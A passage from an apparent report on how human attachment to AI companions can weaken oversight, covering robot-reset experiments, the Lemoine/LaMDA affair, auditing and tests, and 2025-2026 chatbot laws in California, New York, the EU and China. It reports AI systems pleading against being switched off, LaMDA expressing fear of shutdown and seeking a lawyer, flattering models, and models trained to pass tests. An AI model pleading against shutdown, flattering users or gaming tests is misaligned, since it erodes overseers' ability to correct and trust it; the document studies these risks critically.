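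The published statistics imply an average a little above 8, so most people expected to put safety first. How human the robot looked in a photograph had no significant effect on their willingness to reset it. More empathetic people expected to feel worse about the reset but were no less willing to do it. This resembles the 2018 result, in which liking the robot was linked to stress but not to the decision.

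People who tend to attribute minds to things such as computers and oceans were less willing to reset the robot. The effect was modest, with a three-point difference on the ten-point scale for this tendency corresponding to a difference of about one point in willingness. The result suggests that believing a machine has a mind may make people more reluctant to shut it down than affection for it does. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, belief that AI systems are conscious rose steadily as the model became more sociable, so a sociable manner might weaken oversight by encouraging that belief, even if affection alone would not.

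Hromatko and colleagues used a written scenario, and people may find it easier to reset an imaginary robot than one they have lived with for two years. All the participants read the plea, so the study can't show how much it reduced their willingness to reset the robot.

### The engineer who took LaMDA's side

Overseers paid to find a system's faults can also come to its defence. *Google Suspends Senior Engineer After He Claims LaMDA is Sentient* (BigDATAwire, 2022) reports that in 2021 Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI organisation, began talking to LaMDA, an experimental conversational model, to test it for hate speech. He came to believe that it was sentient. *LaMDA Comes Alive?* describes transcripts he gave to Google, in which a chatbot based on the model discussed its rights and expressed a fear of being turned off.

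Google put Lemoine on leave in June 2022 for breaking its confidentiality rules. The company objected to his contact with a member of a congressional committee and to his hiring a lawyer to defend LaMDA. Lemoine disputed that he had hired the lawyer. He said he had only made the introduction, after LaMDA asked him to find it an attorney (Lodewick, 2022, *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record*). Google later fired him.

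Lemoine's defense of LaMDA may not meet the third condition of the definition of capture. He defended the system after his employer told him there was plenty of evidence against his view, but if he sincerely thought LaMDA was a person, that belief was reason enough to defend it, and affection need not have been the cause. Evidence about sentience is also harder to assess than evidence about wrong answers. His error, if it was one, was about what the system was, and working in the field did not protect him from it.

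He also kept reporting faults after his dismissal, arguing that the chatbot was racist and biased as well as sentient, according to Prater (2022) in *Google's AI chatbot*. A person can apparently oppose switching a system off and still criticise what it says, so an overseer who is unreliable on one question may remain useful on the other.

Google, not Lemoine, had the authority to decide about LaMDA, and it investigated his claims and rejected them. Google had a commercial interest in doing so, but Kahn (2022) reports in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* that almost all AI researchers outside the dispute agreed that he was wrong.

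## Checks that do not rely on the attached user

Lemoine's defence of LaMDA did not settle the model's future, because Google had given that decision to other people. The same approach could work more widely. Even if a developer or legislature assumed that users' judgement of their own AI was worthless, it could still limit how the system behaves, test it, have people who don't use it review it, or impose legal duties on its provider. Each check misses something, and each depends on people who may resist the AI's charm but might still be swayed by money or a good argument.

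### Limits on how the system behaves

A design limit takes effect before a user has formed any bond. In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, most of them at Google, propose the basic limit that developers should not deliberately design an assistant to create emotional dependence, for example by having it suggest that it missed the user. They also point out that people see human traits in machines largely involuntarily, so users can become dependent even if no one intended it. They suggest learning from therapists, whose professional norms combine friendliness with steps to keep some emotional distance.

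Limits on an AI pleading or claiming to have feelings are probably the most valuable ones for oversight. In the robot experiments, people were less willing to switch off or reset a robot if it begged them not to, or if they readily saw minds in things. Users would lose little from such limits, since they could still enjoy the jokes of a companion that lets them leave without complaint.

Making assistants less sociable by default would have greater drawbacks. In Kirk and colleagues' month-long trial, the sociable models had no lasting benefit for people's emotional health, so the average user would lose some enjoyment and a brief lift in mood. The loss would be greater for the people who benefit most, such as someone housebound with few visitors. *All Too Human?*, by Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, also describes the effects of humanlike AI as often benign. If users could change the default,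 those who benefit could make their assistant more sociable again, though the users most prone to attachment may be the first to do so.

Replika users' posts became sadder when the company removed a feature they valued, so a sudden limit on existing companions could cause some of the distress it was meant to prevent. Limits would be kinder if they applied only to new companions or were phased in.

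Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, question whether AI needs to hold a conversation. They suggest sliders, structured queries and visual displays that let people see how the output changes when they change the input. Typed language would still be available as an extra. One of their examples is Google's NotebookLM, which organises its answers around documents the user uploaded and cites them. The researchers also object to systems that call themselves "I", because this suggests there is someone to talk to.

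People presumably become attached to a set of sliders less easily than to a chatbot, but they can overtrust a machine with no personality, as the crew of the Royal Majesty did. Ghosh and colleagues base their case on existing research and examples, and did not compare the two kinds of interface in an experiment. They accept that conversation helps some disabled people and language learners. Anyone who uses a chatbot for company also wants the conversation itself.

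Design limits cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to restrict. A companion that never pleads or flatters can still be available every night for ten years. The developers who set the limits also see the usage figures, and if only one company makes its product less appealing, it may lose customers to competitors.

### Testing the model and following its users

Developers can test for companion-like behaviour before anyone has become attached to the model. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models, which shows that such testing is practical. An accuracy test can include messages from users who sound sad or state a false belief, where Ibrahim and colleagues found most of the damage from warmth training. A required test for sycophancy might have stopped OpenAI from releasing its flattering update.

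These tests can't show how a month with the model affects people. Manzini and colleagues want developers to monitor users in pilot studies or, with their consent, after release, and to look separately at vulnerable groups. They also call for tests of emotional dependence. They recommend this because developers rely on preferences revealed by clicks and ratings, which are only a "remote proxy" for what people care about more deeply.

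Long trials are expensive. Kirk and colleagues found that sociable models raised by about four percentage points the share of people who came to want the AI more while liking it less. A developer would need about 1,500 people in each group for a month to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. If a more serious harm affected one user in 1,000, each group would contain only one or two cases, too few to tell from chance. The developer might also have replaced the model before the results came in.

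A reasonable compromise would be to run the quick behavioural tests on every release, with an occasional long trial to check that the behaviour still predicts what happens to users. Doctors similarly use blood pressure as a stand-in for the strokes they want to prevent.

Tests can also give misleading results. A language model often does the scoring, and it may favour the same kinds of answers as the model it scores. Developers can also train a model to pass a known test without improving how it behaves elsewhere. In a long trial, the people filling in the questionnaires may be attached to the AI by the end. It would be better to record measures that attachment is less likely to distort, such as how many planted errors participants catch and how much time they spend with other people.

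### Reviewers who do not use the system

A developer could also have people other than a system's users investigate its faults and decide its future. Reports from attached users would still be valuable, since these users often notice early that something has changed.

Reviewers who work from records are not exposed to an AI's voice and timing, or to the feeling of being known by it. But records still contain the AI's arguments, and a reviewer with no affection for it could believe its long and plausible account of what it did. Reviewers should therefore start with evidence the AI did not write, such as a log of the files it changed or the payments it made.

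This kind of check is harder with an AI companion, which may do nothing but talk. A transcript can show that the companion told someone to stop taking their medicine, but may not show whether they stopped. Reading the transcript also means reading some of the most private things that person has written, so reviewers need either consent or a very good reason.

Adding a second reviewer helps less if both see the same material. Suppose each misses 30% of serious faults. Both will miss the same fault 9% of the time if their misses are independent, but could do so up to 30% of the time if the same persuasive explanation misleads them both. It therefore makes sense to give them different evidence.

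Rotating reviewers is a precaution against attachment that builds up slowly. Kirk and colleagues found lasting effects from a month of conversations but not from a single one. This suggests replacing reviewers before they have spent weeks with a system, although the trial studied ordinary users rather than reviewers. However, a new reviewer doesn't know how the system normally behaves.

California's new law on children and companion chatbots, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires a limited form of independent review, with an outside audit due by 1 January 2029 and every two years after that. Unless another bill, AB 1405, takes effect first, the auditor must have no financial interest in the company, and the fee must not depend on the result.

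The company still chooses and pays its auditor, who has a reason to want the next contract, and the law does not require companies to rotate auditors. Auditors check whether the company has followed its own policies, and the public sees only a summary. Until 2032, the law also exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. The exemption probably covers many makers of specialist companion apps, whose users are more likely than most to become attached.

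### What California and New York require

Some legal duties give users information and leave them to act on it, while others bind the provider regardless of what users notice or feel. The laws that both states passed in 2025 lean towards informing users, while their 2026 laws go much further in controlling the product.

New York's 2025 law requires that every user get a notice that they are "not communicating with a human". According to New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025), the notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours in a continuing one. The state can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, according to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*. A neighbouring provision, Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*, binds the provider directly by requiring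 a system that detects suicidal users and refers them to a crisis service.

California's 2025 law, SB 243, also requires a suicide protocol, but a provider has to disclose that its chatbot is an AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. Users the provider knows to be minors always get the disclosure and a reminder every three hours to take a break, according to Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025). An earlier version, summarised by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would have reminded every user. It would also have required reasonable steps to stop companions from encouraging more use or rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as a slot machine does. Lawmakers removed this requirement, which would have done the most to restrain the design of companions for adults.

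They have since restored some of it for children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026, with OpenAI's support, as Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports. From 1 July 2027, providers must take reasonable measures to stop a companion from doing any of the following with a child:

- claiming to be conscious or to have emotions
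- discouraging breaks
- expressing romantic interest
- encouraging reliance on it for emotional support
- flattering the child out of proportion to the context.

Unless a parent changes the settings, the companion's long-term memory and push notifications must also be off, and a child can use it for at most one hour at a time and two hours a day.

SB 1119 also deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, and doesn't delay when that deletion takes effect. Most California laws take effect on 1 January, so SB 243's break reminders seem likely to lapse six months before the new protections begin.

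New York followed on 28 October, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). *S. 9051-B* (New York State Senate, 2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features, including flattery, emotional appeals, implying a personal relationship, and asking about the user's feelings unprompted. A chatbot also may not use personal information that the user revealed more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. Each violation can cost up to $25,000.

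Both states' limits on memory may do little to reduce attachment, since memory hardly affected it among the adults in Kirk and colleagues' trial. They may still be worthwhile for other reasons, such as privacy. The rules on flattery and claimed feelings are closer to what the evidence supports.

Lawmakers wrote these restrictions for children, but a provider must also apply them to adults whose age it hasn't established. New York does not let a provider take a user's word that they are an adult. Once an adult has passed an age check, the restrictions no longer apply. Ordinary consumer law may help adults more. Levy reports that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging among other things that its chatbot deceived adults.

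Neither state's 2026 law protects people who oversee AI at work, so an engineer who supervises an AI agent all day has no protection from its flattery under either law. California's excludes chatbots that an employer provides only to its staff for work, and New York's excludes systems that a business uses internally or to make its employees more productive. These exclusions are understandable in laws about children.

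### Rules in Europe and China

The EU's AI Act uses both approaches. Article 50, the labelling rule, doesn't apply where it is obvious that the user is dealing with an AI, as it usually is with a companion app. Article 5 prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. It applies even if the victim never notices them, but it would be difficult to prove that a friendly manner caused significant harm.

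Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee and stop them. Overseers must be able to stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on the system, which is hard for someone who is fond of it. The Act has a stronger safeguard for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. Most companion chatbots are not on the Act's high-risk list, so neither rule would cover them.

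In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China proposed rules for AI services that imitate human personality. Providers would have to show a reminder after two hours of continuous use, recognise signs of dependence and intervene, and let users leave easily. They could not rely on users to report dependence, and would also have to monitor users' emotions. Many people would find that monitoring more troubling than the attachment.

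| Rule | Whom it protects | Does it depend on someone noticing? |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 2025 notices | All users | Yes, the user |
| California's SB 243 notice | Users who might be misled | Yes, the user |
| Both states' suicide protocols | All users | No |
| California's SB 1119 | Children, and users of unknown age | Only for its AI notices and usage reminders |
| New York's S. 9051-B | Children, and users of unknown age | No |
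| EU AI Act, Article 50 | People who might not realise it is an AI | Yes, the user |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Everyone | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People affected by high-risk systems | Yes, the overseer |
| China's 2025 proposal | All users | Only for its reminders |

### What a reminder every three hours can do

Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman, explained the theory behind the reminders in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. He thinks people know they are talking to an AI but start to treat it as human anyway, and that a reminder "interrupts that process". His theory is plausible, but it is not evidence that reminders work.

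The indirect evidence is discouraging. Labels barely made an AI's arguments less persuasive. In Kleinert and colleagues' experiment, labels did make students feel less close to their partner, but the label gave them new information, whereas a reminder repeats what companion users already know.

Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial talked to their AI for five to ten minutes each weekday, or at most a little over three hours in the whole month, yet their sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew. A three-hour reminder would never have appeared, and California's limits for children would not have stopped any of the conversations. Those limits allow 60 hours in a 30-day month, about 18 times the trial's maximum.

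Reminders may still help people who talk for hours without noticing the time, and they are easy to add. A researcher could test this by randomly assigning companion users to see a notice that the companion is an AI, a suggestion to take a break, or nothing, then following them for a few months. The suggestion to take a break seems more promising than the notice because it gives users something to do.

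### Whether adults should be protected from their own attachments

The case for protecting adults starts from doubts about consent. In *We need to prepare for 'addictive intelligence'*, Pataranutaporn and Mahari argue that people worry too much about AI subverting human control and too little about it seducing them. They describe AI companions as "simultaneously superior and submissive" because they offer the charm of all human culture while deferring to the user. Pataranutaporn and Mahari doubt that anyone can meaningfully consent to such an unequal relationship, especially when the alternative for many people is nothing at all.

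According to Manzini and colleagues, consent requires a person to be capable of deciding, free from control by others, and properly informed. An adult who downloads a companion may meet all three conditions on the first day, but can hardly be informed about a bond that will form over the next six months. By the time it has formed, leaving may be so hard that the choice to stay is no longer fully free. The relationship is also one-sided, because an AI has nothing to lose by manipulating people, whereas a friend who does so risks their anger and the loss of their respect.

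There is also a good case on the other side. Adults are free to form unwise attachments to other people, and Manzini and colleagues acknowledge that people regularly depend on each other, often unequally. They set out only minimum standards: a relationship should on balance benefit the user, leave room for personal growth, respect autonomy and show care for the user's needs. Otherwise, they leave people to decide what kind of relationship they want with an AI, if any. The evidence of harm to the average adult is also modest. And if a lonely person really has no alternative to an AI companion, taking it away leaves them alone without making them any freer.

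Broad rules can also take away useful tools that have little to do with attachment. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* objected that an earlier version of the New York bill would cover homework tutors, language-learning apps and coding assistants. The final law exempts some narrow tools, but only if they can't respond on other topics. Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2025, even though it concerned children, partly because he feared it would amount to a ban (California Legislature, *AB 1064*, 2025).

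The objection to paternalism applies most strongly to rules that restrict what an adult may do, such as a daily time limit, and much less to rules on how the provider behaves. A ban on making users feel guilty when they say goodbye does not override anyone's attachment, since they can still stay all night if they want to. The lack of alternatives supports this kind of rule. A village's only shop can easily overcharge its customers, but the remedy is to control its prices and keep it open.

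Limits on flirtation or flattery are harder to justify for adults, because some people knowingly want both. A default that users can change seems fairer than a ban. Manzini and colleagues suggest considering pop-up messages for adults after long use, and firmer limits that parents can set for their children. An adult could also choose a daily limit in the morning and have the app enforce it at midnight. This still relies on the user's judgement, but they decide at a time when they aren't reading messages that urge them to stay.

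Paternalism means interfering with people for their own good. Withdrawing a system because it endangers other people is not paternalistic, even if some of its users grieve. Those users can reasonably expect notice, an explanation and a chance to object, which many campaigners for GPT-4o felt they had not had. But their attachment doesn't entitle them to decide whether everyone else must bear the risk.
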